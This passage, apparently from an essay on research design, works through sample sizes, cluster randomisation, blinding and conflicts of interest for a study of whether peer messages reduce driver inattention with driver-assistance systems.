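The researchers would need 68 groups of ten drivers per arm, or 1,360 drivers altogether. With groups of five, they would need only about 494 drivers per arm, but the groups might be less like the communities in which owners normally hear from each other. To detect a smaller effect, such as a fall from 40% to 35%, they would need about 2,800 drivers per arm in groups of ten.

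These are large numbers for a study with cameras. If researchers individually randomised 230 drivers, about as many as in the AAA Foundation's project, to two arms, they could reliably detect a fall from 40% only if it reached about 23% or lower. The 14 drivers in the Tesla study were enough to show large changes within the same people, but far too few to detect a modest effect of peers.

The people coding the video shouldn't know which message a driver heard, and software versions should be similar in both arms. The researchers should also count hours of use and keep everyone in the analysis, including people who stop using the system. Coding who is in the car would add little work and would provide measurements, currently lacking, of how passengers affect a driver's attention.

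A carmaker could run the experiment most cheaply, because many cars already have a cabin camera and drivers could agree to take part through an app. But the carmaker would have a stake in the result, so outside researchers should hold the data and publish the study plan before the first message goes out.
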